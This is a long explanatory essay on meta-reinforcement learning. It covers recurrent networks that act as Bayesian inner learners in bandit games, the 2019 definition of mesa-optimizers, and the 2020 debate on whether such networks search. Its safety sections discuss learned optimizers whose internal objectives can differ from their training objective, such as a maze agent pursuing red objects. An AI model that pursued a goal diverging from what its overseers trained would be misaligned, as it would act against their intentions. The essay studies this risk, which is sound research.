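Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Arm B gives the same reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two pulls remain.

Pulling A twice earns 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 on average. B pays only 0.5 on average, so it looks worse. But a first pull of B also shows something about B. After s successes and f failures, the expected payout of B is

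(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

which is 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. A player who tries B first should therefore stay with B after a success and move to A after a failure. The expected total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

Pulling B first yields more reward than pulling A twice, but by less than 0.01. If A yielded 0.56 per pull instead of 0.55, pulling A twice would be better (1.12 against 1.113). The two plans are equal when A yields exactly 5/9. With three pulls left and A at 0.55, the best plan that begins with B yields 1.725, while pulling A every time yields 1.65. The gap is larger because there are more pulls left in which to use the result of the first.

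The full belief about B is a curve over all the probabilities between 0 and 1, but two counts determine the whole curve. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The player needs only these counts and the number of pulls left, and doesn't have to work out the sums above during play. Training could store the rule "with no results and two pulls left, try B" in the weights, and the network would then behave optimally without comparing any plans. Ortega and colleagues call such a calculation amortized because the work happens during training. Whether a network that tracks beliefs and applies stored rules counts as an optimizer is a separate question.

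### Counting coin tosses

A frozen network with a fixed starting state is a state machine. Each input moves its memory from one state to another, and each state produces an output. The ideal machine for predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias has one state for each pair of heads and tails counts. In a diagram, these states form a triangular grid where many paths meet, because heads-then-tails leads to the same counts as tails-then-heads. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses therefore lead to only 11 states.

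Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells to predict such coins, using 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they reduced its memory states to two dimensions and plotted them, the plot closely resembled the ideal grid. This result rests on one small network and a comparison by eye. They also point out that training does not force the network to merge equivalent histories into one state, and that networks with different starting weights can end up as different machines.

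What the network computes depends on the training signal as well as the tasks. The same paper describes a variant in which the network learns to predict the actions of experts who already know which task they are in. Ideally, a network trained this way would learn Thompson sampling, which is not Bayes-optimal for reward, as its failure in the eleven-armed bandit illustrates.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that a network can acquire an inner learner when nobody has designed a set of tasks. A predictor with a limited number of memory states, reading one endless stream of data, must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each return works like a reset, and the data that follows works like a new task, because the source of the data may be in a different condition each time. Ordinary training on the stream therefore has the same structure as training on many tasks. They call this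 spontaneous meta-learning and warn that it is hard to control what the network learns from it. They connect it with open problems in AI safety, but their argument is theoretical and they report no experiment on it.

### Comparing trained and ideal players

A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough test of the Bayesian account in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a biased coin or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean, and four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps, and the networks were LSTMs with 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

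Mikulik and colleagues first compared the network's behaviour with the ideal player's. In the prediction tasks, they gave both the same observations and measured how far apart their predicted probabilities were. In the bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. Across ten trained networks per task, the differences were so small that the researchers called the two kinds of player virtually indistinguishable. The training runs started out differently but converged on the same behaviour. In the bandit tasks, the ideal player followed the Gittins index, which is only near-optimal in these 20-step games, so a close match shows near-optimal behaviour at best.

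The network could behave like the ideal player but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states. They used the computer science concept of simulation, in which one machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the two make corresponding moves and give the same outputs. They fed identical histories to the network and the ideal player, then trained a small feedforward network to translate the states of one into those of the other. To make the comparison manageable, they compressed the LSTM's 64 or 512 memory values to between two and four dimensions, as many as the ideal player's statistics required. After training, those dimensions accounted for between 88 and 97 percent of the variation in the network's memory.

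Translation from the network to the ideal player worked well. Mikulik and colleagues could recover the ideal player's statistics from the network's memory, and the ideal player's outputs for those statistics matched the network's. On its own, this result is weaker than it sounds, because in the bandit tasks they could often recover the statistics about as accurately from untrained networks. A large random network tends to send every history to a different point in its memory, so the statistics can be recovered even if the network doesn't use them. The outputs are also bound to agree once the statistics can be recovered and the network already behaves like the ideal player.

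The reverse translation is more demanding. Mikulik and colleagues took a state of the ideal player, placed the corresponding state in the network's memory and checked what the network did next. Its outputs did not always match the ideal player's. They attribute the mismatches to the network storing more than it needs. For the ideal player, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same state, but the network may store them differently, in which case no single network state corresponds to the ideal one. The procedure may also have added some error, because it set the remaining dimensions of the network's memory to their average values. The evidence supports the claim that the networks track what an ideal player tracks and act on it almost optimally, but it does not show that they store it as a clean pair of counts.

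Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the belief-state account without examining activations. They trained an ordinary meta-RL network and a second network whose memory they erased after each episode. From the second episode onwards, they gave the second network the identity of the current task instead. They reasoned that if the two networks performed alike, the information the ordinary network carried between episodes was a belief about the task.

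The two performed alike. In a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both earned 9.5 out of 10, which is what a player averages by guessing once and choosing correctly after that. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. But each environment contained only two tasks, and one episode was enough to tell them apart, so the network needed to remember only which task it was in. The experiment never required a graded belief, as the two-pull example does.

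### The order in which the network learns

An inner learner that approximates Bayesian inference should resemble an ideal player throughout a task. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared how trained LSTMs learn a problem while their weights are frozen to how conventional neural networks learn the same problem during training.

The simplest problems were linear functions, which stretch their inputs by different factors in different directions. Conventional deep networks learn the strongly stretched directions first. When Rabinowitz made one direction's stretch factor 50 times smaller, a conventional network took about 9 times as long to learn that direction, but the inner learner took only 1.05 times as long. The inner learner learned all the directions together and needed roughly a thousandth as much data as the conventional network.

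Functions built from five sine waves gave a similar result. A conventional network took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, and the inner learner took 1.5 times as long. In a third problem, the player saw one of five signals, each marking a situation with its own best action. Improving in one situation slowed the conventional learner in the others, so it needed about 400 times as many steps to learn the last situation as the first. The inner learner needed 4.3 times as many, close to the 3.9 times Rabinowitz measured when a separate network handled each situation.

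Rabinowitz also worked out how ideal or nearly ideal Bayesian inference would learn the two kinds of function, and it too learned all the parts together. An LSTM trained conventionally on one fixed function learned its parts one after another, so the architecture did not cause the difference. The results are evidence against an inner learner that learns the way a deep network does in training. They do not rule out every form of gradient descent, because on a linear model with a single layer of weights and evenly spread inputs, gradient descent also learns all directions at the same relative pace.

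### Reading the learning rule from small networks

The earlier two-step experiments did not settle whether the network planned ahead or merely tracked which state was currently better and applied a fixed habit. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) developed a method that helps distinguish these explanations. They trained very small networks, often with one to four units, to predict each subject's next choice from its previous actions and rewards, where the subjects were mainly animals and people. These networks predicted choices better than any of more than 30 standard models of animal learning, and they were small enough to examine completely.

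To see the learning rule, Ji-An and colleagues expressed the player's current preference as the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over the other, and plotted how much each possible outcome changed that preference against its previous value. Different learning rules produce differently shaped plots. For a Bayesian player in a task where one of two actions is better, getting no reward from one action has the same effect as getting a reward from the other. A simple model-free learner drifts towards indifference when rewards stop. The network fitted to one monkey's choices looked more like the model-free learner, so the method does not always find Bayesian inference.

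Ji-An and colleagues then trained a larger network by meta-RL on a two-step task and plotted its preferences directly. The plot resembled that of a Bayesian player with a single belief number and differed from those of model-based learners. The latent-state explanation therefore fits this network better than planning does. This was not one of the 2018 networks, and the result does not apply to the 32-state environment, where Wang and colleagues had found better evidence of look-ahead.

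The trained network closely but imperfectly matched an exact Bayesian player, whose next preference depends only on its current preference and the latest outcome. The network's change in preference also depended slightly on earlier events, which Ji-An and colleagues call a history effect. This fits Mikulik and colleagues' suggestion that networks represent equivalent histories differently, and here those differences had a small influence on behaviour.

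More recent work studies behaviour over longer periods. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) assumes that a recurrent policy's memory summarizes past interaction, and examines how the network combines its moment-to-moment decisions into a coherent long-term strategy. A belief state alone does not explain this, because it specifies only what the network has to remember, and many different mechanisms could turn the same belief into a sequence of actions.

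### Where the Bayesian account fails

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) names two conditions that this account depends on. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayes-optimal solution, and training must reach that setting. The paper says it is far from clear that real networks meet either condition.

The first condition fails when capacity is limited. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network that received only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply. Extending the window to the whole lifetime restored nearly all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. The memory a task requires depends on how many histories can share a state. Predicting coin tosses requires little memory because their order doesn't matter. In the worst case, as Ortega and colleagues note,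 every history needs its own response, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime.

A tight limit on processing can also lead a network to use a different strategy, not just a noisier version of the optimal one. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes recurrent networks trained on a task that people had also performed. Without added constraints, the networks adopted an optimal strategy, but a processing bottleneck shifted them towards a hierarchical one.

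In the 2016 experiments, imperfect training is a more likely problem than limited capacity. An exact belief state for Duan and colleagues' game with 50 arms and 500 pulls requires 100 counts, but their imitation test suggested that training was the obstacle. Mikulik and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Three units per layer would in principle have been enough for their prediction tasks, but they used 32 because the smallest networks took longer to train and gave less consistent results.

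The Bayesian account is a poor guide to what the inner learner does in a network whose training stopped early or got stuck, because a half-trained network does not simply perform a weaker version of Bayesian inference. On the linear functions, Rabinowitz found that inner learners early in training were better at the weakly stretched directions than at the strongly stretched ones, the reverse of the order in a conventional network. Ji-An and colleagues found that, before training had converged, their meta-RL network did not match any known model of learning.

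Tasks outside the training distribution cause two kinds of failure, and Rabinowitz's experiments contain an example of each. In the first, a network was trained only on functions made of medium and fast waves. When a test function also contained slower waves, the network ignored them completely. An ideal Bayesian learner with the same experience would do this too, because it would give slow waves a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. So the network's behaviour was Bayesian, but its assumptions were wrong for the new task.

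The network failed differently on linear functions. When a test function stretched its inputs much more than was usual in training, the network underestimated the stretch, and the error grew with the stretch. Extreme functions were rare but not impossible under the training distribution, and the data contained very little noise, so by Rabinowitz's formula for ideal inference, a few examples would be enough to identify even an extreme function. The network had approximated Bayesian inference only over the range that training covered. Training on functions with larger stretches moved that range upwards.

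Alver and Precup use the belief-state account to explain several failures that other researchers had reported. One network, trained to make a simulated ant walk forwards, could not make it walk backwards. They think it failed because walking backwards was not among the tasks over which it had learned to form beliefs. They also argue that networks do badly when rewards are rare because without rewards they cannot update their beliefs. This second explanation is less convincing, because the absence of a reward is also evidence. In their own corridor task, a player who finds nothing at one end can conclude that the goal is at the other. An ideal player would use that information, so a network that does not has probably failed to learn the ideal policy.

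A network that fits the account exactly still ignores risk, which may matter in practice. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents maximize only the average return. In the two-pull example, a Bayes-optimal player always tries B first because this raises the average by 0.008. But it also raises the chance of winning nothing from 20.25 to 22.5 percent, so a cautious player might prefer A.

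Such agents also act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain to be. A network trained on one family of bandits, for example, treats a machine unlike any in that family as if it were one of them. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* proposes changes to training that make agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge, and reports that the changes worked on simple decision problems.

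## Whether the trained network counts as an optimizer

A network can track its beliefs almost perfectly and act on them almost optimally without any internal search for good actions. Whether such a network counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. The usual starting point is the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer".

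### The definition of June 2019

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through settings of a network's weights for ones that score better. A planning program that examines possible plans and keeps the best one also meets it.

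On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the cap's designer compared ways of holding water and nothing inside the cap does. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that image classifiers are not in general optimizers themselves, although training has optimized them for low error. They take the bottle cap example from an essay by Daniel Filan. When Filan (2021) interviewed Hubinger two years later, Hubinger still described the paper's subject as a model that is itself trying to do some search.

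The other terms build on this definition. The base optimizer is the process that selects the network, and the base objective is the criterion it uses. In meta-reinforcement learning, these are the training algorithm and the expected reward over a lifetime. If the selected network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can agree on the training tasks and differ on others. A network that does not search has no mesa-objective, even if its behavior looks purposeful. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to the whole network when the algorithm it runs is an optimization algorithm, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

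"Mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta", and the two are easy to confuse here because the networks of 2016 came out of research on *meta*-learning. A meta-optimizer, such as a system built to tune a gradient descent process, works one level above the base optimizer, and its assigned task is optimization. A mesa-optimizer works one level below, and its assigned task can be anything. It optimizes because doing so helps with that task. Duan and colleagues' training algorithm had the task of earning reward in bandits and mazes, so any optimizer it produced would be a mesa-optimizer, even though the researchers were hoping for an inner learner. Hubinger and colleagues allow for such cases when they describe some meta-learning research as an attempt to make use of mesa-optimization.

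### What the 2019 paper says about these networks

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the recurrent networks of 2016 twice, with different degrees of confidence. The first time, in a note on what a neural network that optimizes might look like, they describe two systems whose designers built the optimization in: TreeQN, which performs a tree search over predicted future states, and Universal Planning Networks, which plan by gradient descent. They then cite Duan and colleagues, and another 2016 paper on learned optimizers, as demonstrating that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. From this they infer that training alone might produce a similar planner.

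Hubinger and colleagues are more careful in their review of related work. They write that Wang and colleagues "claim" to have produced a network with its own optimization procedure, and that Duan and colleagues "claim" that their trained system is itself doing reinforcement learning. They conclude that this research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research", but do not say that it has produced one.

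The cautious version is better supported. Duan and colleagues reported total rewards on bandits and path lengths in mazes. These results are evidence about behaviour, which the 2019 definition expressly excludes as a criterion. Hubinger and colleagues summarize Wang and colleagues as arguing that a network able to solve very varied tasks without retraining must have its own learning procedure. That inference is reasonable, but concluding that the network has an optimization procedure also requires assuming that whatever learns also searches.

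It is hard to say whether the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(r − V), is an optimizer. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½(r − V)², so it looks like optimization. But if α is set to 1/n for the nth reward, V is simply the average reward so far, and a player can get the same number by dividing the total reward by the number of pulls. Gradient descent suggests a search through possible values of V, but neither procedure proposes several candidates and compares them. If the rule nevertheless counts as an optimizer, its objective is an accurate estimate rather than a high reward, and that objective is of little concern to safety researchers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

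### Three programs that play alike

The two-pull game from the discussion of Bayesian play is small enough to test the definition on. Arm A gives a reward with a known probability of 0.55, and arm B's probability is unknown. The best strategy is to try B first and switch to A only if B fails, and at least three programs play this way.

The simplest is a table indexed by counts, with three entries: pull B when there are no results, pull B after one success on B, and pull A after one failure on B.

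Another program computes a score for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher score. Arm A always scores 0.55. Let μ be B's expected payout given the results so far, and μ⁺ what that expectation would become after one more success. With one pull left, B's score is μ. With two pulls left, it is

μ(1 + μ⁺) / (1 + μ),

which at the start of the game, with μ = 1/2 and μ⁺ = 2/3, comes to 5/9. This is slightly more than 0.55, so the program pulls B. On the next pull B scores 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the result, and the program stays or moves accordingly.

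The last program looks ahead. For each possible first pull, it computes the updated beliefs after each possible result, finds the best second pull in each case, and adds up the expected rewards. It gets 1.108 for starting with B and 1.10 for starting with A, so it pulls B.

An observer who sees only the pulls cannot tell these programs apart, but only the look-ahead program meets the definition of an optimizer, because it generates plans and ranks them by expected total reward. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model like the table, which stores a separate output for every input, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

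Only the look-ahead program clearly searches, and the scoring program is harder to classify. Under a literal reading of the definition, it searches a space of two arms for the one with the higher score. But an image classifier also computes a number for each label and picks the largest, and the 2019 paper does not count classifiers as optimizers in general. B's score is also not the objective of the game. The figure 5/9 is the payout rate of A at which the two plans break even, and whoever derived the formula found it by comparing the plans before the program ran. It seems more natural to say that the scoring program uses the result of a search than that it performs one, though the definition does not specify how many candidates, or how much computation at the moment of choice, a search requires.

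The evidence that trained networks hold belief states doesn't distinguish between the three programs, because all of them require the same counts. Mikulik and colleagues recovered an ideal player's statistics from a network's memory, but each program would have to store those statistics. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which builds a research programme in psychology on their result, describes meta-learning as a way to construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, but such an algorithm can be either a table or a planner.

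Changing the game is more informative. Suppose A's known rate rises to 0.56 and the programs receive the new figure. The table still starts with B, which is now a small mistake, while the other two programs switch to A. If the game lasts three pulls, the look-ahead program only needs to look one pull further, but the scoring program has no formula for three pulls. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of flexibility from mesa-optimizers, because a system that searches can work out a good action for a situation that training never covered. But success on changed tasks is only indirect evidence of search, since a scoring program with a more general formula would also succeed, and a network that searched with a mistaken model of the new task could fail.

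### How much fits into a small network

The size of a network limits which of these programs it can contain. None of the papers makes the following count, but it uses only the sizes they report. In a game with two arms and 100 pulls, the player has seen between 0 and 99 results before each choice. Four numbers summarize them, namely the successes and failures on each arm. The number of ways to choose four counts that add up to at most 99 is

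103 × 102 × 101 × 100 / 24 = 4,421,275.

Wang and colleagues played this game with an LSTM of 48 units. It has 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 weights in its recurrent connections, and about 10,000 parameters including the input connections. Even at 32 bits each, these hold roughly 330,000 bits, so the network can't contain a literal table with a separate yes-or-no entry for each of 4.4 million states.

The network can easily contain a compact rule. The best choice usually changes smoothly as the counts change, so a formula with a few terms could reproduce most of the table. Ruling out a stored table therefore does not establish that the network searches.

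The argument also fails for easier tasks. When one arm pays off with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, the player needs only the tally k, which takes at most 199 values in 100 pulls. A table of 199 entries would easily fit in the same network. Duan and colleagues' smallest game, with 5 arms and 10 pulls, has 92,378 count states. Their network of 256 GRU units had 196,608 recurrent weights, so size alone does not rule out a table there either.

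The same figures count against exhaustive look-ahead. To plan the whole 100-pull game, a program must assign a value to each of the 4.4 million states. Between two pulls, the LSTM performs a single update that uses each of its roughly 10,000 parameters about once, which is too little computation to finish the task. It might look a pull or two ahead, or spread a longer calculation over several steps by storing partial results in memory. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues list such memory among the features that favour mesa-optimization. Wang and colleagues' best evidence of look-ahead came from the 32-state environment, where the network had five extra steps before its first move, which the bandit networks did not have.

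### When training would favour search

Hubinger and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect search in networks trained on varied tasks. They imagine an environment with N different instances, each of which calls for a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total budget P of "optimization power", measured by how many times it can halve the set of remaining possibilities. It can spend the budget on tuning the network's behaviour for each instance, or on building a network that does x units of optimizing for itself whenever it meets an instance. Building such a network costs f(x). The rest of the budget has to be divided among all N instances, so the best choice of x is the one that maximizes

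(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If f(x) = x², for example, the best x is N/2, as long as the budget allows it. The network should then do 1 unit of its own optimizing with 2 instances and 50 units with 100. The more varied the environment, the more optimizing the network should do itself.

The bandit experiments do not meet this model's main assumption, although meta-reinforcement learning seems to fit the model well because it trains on a great variety of tasks. Two slot-machine problems with different payout rates do not need different policies in the relevant sense, because one rule that takes the counts as input handles both. A distribution with infinitely many payout rates can therefore have an effective N close to 1. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules solve perfectly, so training does not need to produce a mesa-optimizer.

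Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on a network's computing time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, and a penalty on its description length to favour search, since a search procedure is a short way to describe a complicated policy. The LSTM in the bandit experiments was limited in both respects, with few parameters to describe it and only one update per pull to compute with. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and it can't be used to estimate which limit would have the stronger effect in a network of this kind.

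### The dispute of August 2020

In August 2020 Adam Scholl, who did not work in machine learning or safety research, posted notes about these networks on an online forum for AI alignment. The notes were based on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of both papers by Wang and colleagues. The post drew much approval and then an unusually sharp argument, which covered most of the positions on whether the trained network counts as an optimizer.

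Scholl observed that the networks kept improving after their weights were frozen, so they must have been learning through their activations. According to Botvinick, the DeepMind researchers had not set out to design a meta-learning algorithm, and were surprised when one appeared in a network with memory that they had trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl considered the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. Because it arose under such general conditions, he also took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

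Rohin Shah, a reinforcement learning researcher, accepted the observation but not the inference drawn from it. He argued that the best policy for a bandit with unknown payout rates has to keep track of past rewards, and that reinforcement learning, where it works, finds policies close to the best one. Anyone who knows the basic theory of partially observable problems would therefore have predicted the result and has no reason to change their mind on seeing it. An agent playing the video game Pong looks at where the ball is before moving its paddle, which nobody finds remarkable, and a bandit player uses its past rewards in the same way. Shah thought the bandit player's behaviour gets called "learning" only because bandits have a long history as a problem for learning algorithms.

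He did not object to saying that the network had acquired a learning algorithm, but he did object to what people concluded from it. If "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, he argued, the experiments provide almost no evidence of it, since a network can behave well without searching. If it means only that the trained policy adapts without further changes to its weights, he argued, then any intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning would have to do that, and we learn nothing new from the experiments.

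Shah's premise that training finds near-optimal policies is the weakest part of his argument. He attached caveats to it himself, among them that reinforcement learning often needs heavy tuning, and he allowed that someone who had expected it to fail on bandits could reasonably learn something from its success. The simulated Harlow task supports these caveats, since most of Wang and colleagues' networks fell short of the highest possible performance. Theory predicts what a fully successful network will do but not how often training will succeed, and the experiments provided evidence about the latter. Another participant added that a result may be old news to specialists and still give everyone else good reason to revise their views.

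Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah on the main question. He thought the result was not new, and that it was not really evidence about mesa-optimization because it gave no evidence about the networks' internal structure. He had voted for the post anyway because he wanted the forum to engage more with academic research. He added that the 2019 paper already discussed such work, and he thought Duan and colleagues' networks were a better example than the one Scholl had chosen.

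Research can be the closest thing to producing mesa-optimizers and still provide no evidence about them, though Scholl found this puzzling. "Closest" is a comparison with other machine learning research of 2019, and a recurrent network trained on many tasks has more of the ingredients for internal search than an image classifier has. But the network's rewards and choices provide almost no evidence about whether search actually arose from those ingredients.

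Nevan Wichers made the argument about heuristics before Shah did. He suggested that a network choosing between images might follow a simple rule, such as picking the image with the best recent reward nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. Following such a rule does not involve considering possible actions or evaluating them with a utility function. He added that, to the policy, the reward input is just one more observation, so its presence does not set these networks apart from other agents that see only part of their environment.

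The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that researchers had good reason to think the networks did more than repeat whatever actions had been rewarded. Such repetition would be a poor strategy, and a single unit could carry it out. In his view, the networks performed amortized Bayesian inference, and their activations came to hold the sufficient statistics of the optimal solution.

This succeeds as an answer to the particular rule Wichers had proposed. A player that acts at random one time in ten would choose the losing photograph in about one round in twenty, and the successful networks in the Harlow task did much better. In the eleven-armed bandit, no rule that repeats past winners would start with the arm that never pays best. But Wichers's broader point still holds. Branwen himself observed that once a network has the right statistics, a fairly simple decision rule can be enough to choose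 actions. Applying a simple rule to good statistics is not a search. Some of the tasks hardly even need the statistics, since "keep choosing the photograph that won, and leave the one that lost" is optimal for Harlow's task.

Scholl had further arguments for search. Wang and colleagues had borrowed the two-step task from neuroscience to test whether their network planned ahead, and they reported the pattern expected of a planner. This was the right kind of evidence to look for, but a latent-state player produces the same pattern, and Ji-An and colleagues' later network resembled that player more than a planner. Shah described the 2018 paper as purely about behaviour, but Wang and colleagues had also altered the activity of individual units and analysed how activations in the 32-state environment changed before the network moved. Those analyses bear on internal structure but do not identify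 a search.

Scholl also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' agent could find its way through a maze without something one might call searching. The agent did search the maze by moving through the corridors until it came upon the target, but the 2019 definition requires a system to compare possible routes internally before it takes one. An agent that explored well and remembered where it saw the target would also get faster on the second run, even without comparing routes this way.

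His last argument was that if the prefrontal cortex is a network trained in this way, and people use it to search for plans, then this kind of training can produce search. The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is the theory Wang and colleagues proposed, and evidence for its mechanism is still incomplete. Even if the theory is right, search in a network the size of a human brain is weak evidence that an LSTM with 48 units also searches.

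### Search and control

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to find a middle position between Scholl's and Shah's readings of the networks, using a distinction from his earlier essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can generate candidates, evaluate them and keep the best, as a search algorithm does. A control process acts on the world as it goes along and cannot try out the alternatives. A thermostat, the standard example, pushes the temperature towards a target without comparing possible futures. A controller need not represent its objective explicitly, so an observer may have to infer it from the controller's behaviour. In the essay, Demski points out that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and he defends both as meaningful kinds of optimization.

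Under this distinction, the networks could be either of two kinds of inner optimizer, which Demski called mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. He read Wichers as saying that nobody had shown the networks to be searchers, and he agreed. A mesa-controller sounds less alarming because it does not plan strategically with a model of the world. Demski was not fully reassured, because a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and come up with behaviour that a fixed collection of heuristics would not. He thought this made an inner learner more worrying than a thermostat, even if it never searched.

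He then raised a doubt about whether the networks were learners in any strong sense. In a world where rain always lasts exactly two days, a system that predicts the weather will forecast a second rainy day after the first, which is an ordinary regularity and not learning. If the length of rainy spells varies, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the system's forecasts of rain improve after it has seen a single rainy day, which already looks a little like learning from one example. Suppose the patterns themselves also drift, so that in some months sun and rain alternate and in others a spell becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. A good predictor then has to work out from recent days which pattern currently holds, and it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. But the system was a good model of its data throughout, and nothing new was added to it at any stage.

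The pseudonymous commenter Vaniver described the two ends of this range as task location and task learning. In task location, a system already knows what to do in many environments and only has to find out which one it is in, while in task learning it acquires new abilities. Vaniver placed bandits firmly under task location, which is clearly right for bandits with a few fixed payout rates and fits the Bayesian account. The classification is less clear for Duan and colleagues' random environments, where the network had to discover rewards and transitions for 50 combinations of state and action. The possible tasks there vary so widely that finding out which one applies is hard to distinguish from learning it.

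Demski first wrote that the emergence of inner learners was significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing machine learning. After comments from Shah and others, he marked this as no longer his view and wrote instead that the evidence was small. He said he had no idea whether the networks of Wang and colleagues were true learners or had merely acquired a good model of their tasks. He still became more convinced that trained systems would often pursue the wrong objectives, though more from thinking the issues through than from the experiments.

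### A narrow or a broad definition

Much of the disagreement was about what "optimizer" means. Under the narrow 2019 definition, nobody has shown that the bandit and two-step networks of 2016 to 2018 were mesa-optimizers, and the available evidence mostly suggests that they applied compact rules to a belief state. Under a definition broad enough to include controllers, they were optimizers of a modest kind, because they reliably steered towards high reward on new tasks.

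Demski later argued for the broad definition in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. In his view, a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, because the consequences are what matter. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against, but that is no reason to exclude them from the definition. Demski also calls "search" an extremely ambiguous concept. Various forms of heuristic search lie on a continuum between brute-force search through every strategy and pure recall of memorized ones, and the scoring program in the two-pull game belongs somewhere on it too.

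The 2019 paper gives some support to this position. In its example of a misaligned agent, all the doors in the training mazes are red, and the agent later heads for red objects that are not doors. A learned habit of approaching red things could produce this behavior without any search. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues also say they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Mikulik, one of the co-authors, has since moved some way in this direction. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommends an earlier post of his own as a complement to the 2019 work, partly because it puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization.

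The second half of Shah's dilemma is that a broad definition is uninformative. If every policy that adapts competently is a mesa-optimizer, then so is any capable agent, and a safety researcher who finds that a particular network is a mesa-optimizer learns only that it is capable.

The argument from equal effectiveness also depends on the two systems doing equally well in every situation, which would make their consequences the same. Researchers observe them in only some situations, and the three programs for the two-pull game show that systems that match perfectly on one task can diverge when the task changes. Knowing whether a network searches would help predict what it will do in untested situations. A searcher with the wrong objective could find effective new ways to pursue it, while a stored rule is more likely to fail clumsily. The narrow definition is useful for this prediction, but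 it is a poor way to decide which systems deserve caution, because a system can pursue the wrong goal competently without searching.

It is best to keep the narrow meaning of "mesa-optimizer" for the recurrent networks, but researchers can study their safety without first settling whether they fit it. They can test what a network with frozen weights steers towards on unfamiliar tasks, and how well, before anyone has established whether it compares plans internally.

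## Search and learning rules found inside later networks

A table, a scoring formula and a look-ahead program can play the two-pull game identically, so telling which one a network resembles requires examining its activations and weights. Researchers have since done this with two kinds of network, looking for search in recurrent agents that solve the puzzle game Sokoban and for learning rules such as gradient descent in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

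### An agent that improves when it waits

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban with a model-free algorithm, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a planning procedure. They did this five months before Hubinger and colleagues published their definition of a mesa-optimizer. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

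The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. Every square has its own memory cells, which exchange signals with those of neighbouring squares, and the same weights apply everywhere. In the main version, three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine rounds of computation. The network also keeps its memory from one move to the next.

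This agent sees the whole board and the rules never change, so unlike the networks of 2016, it has no hidden facts to infer. Its memory can help only by storing the results of earlier computation. If its activations become more useful during a level, they probably hold something like a plan rather than a belief about the task.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 percent of test levels. I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84 percent, and two networks with planning built into their structure solved 57 and 56 percent. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more computation but no new information. Performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A fully connected LSTM, the kind of network Wang and colleagues had used for bandits, did not improve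 with the extra steps.

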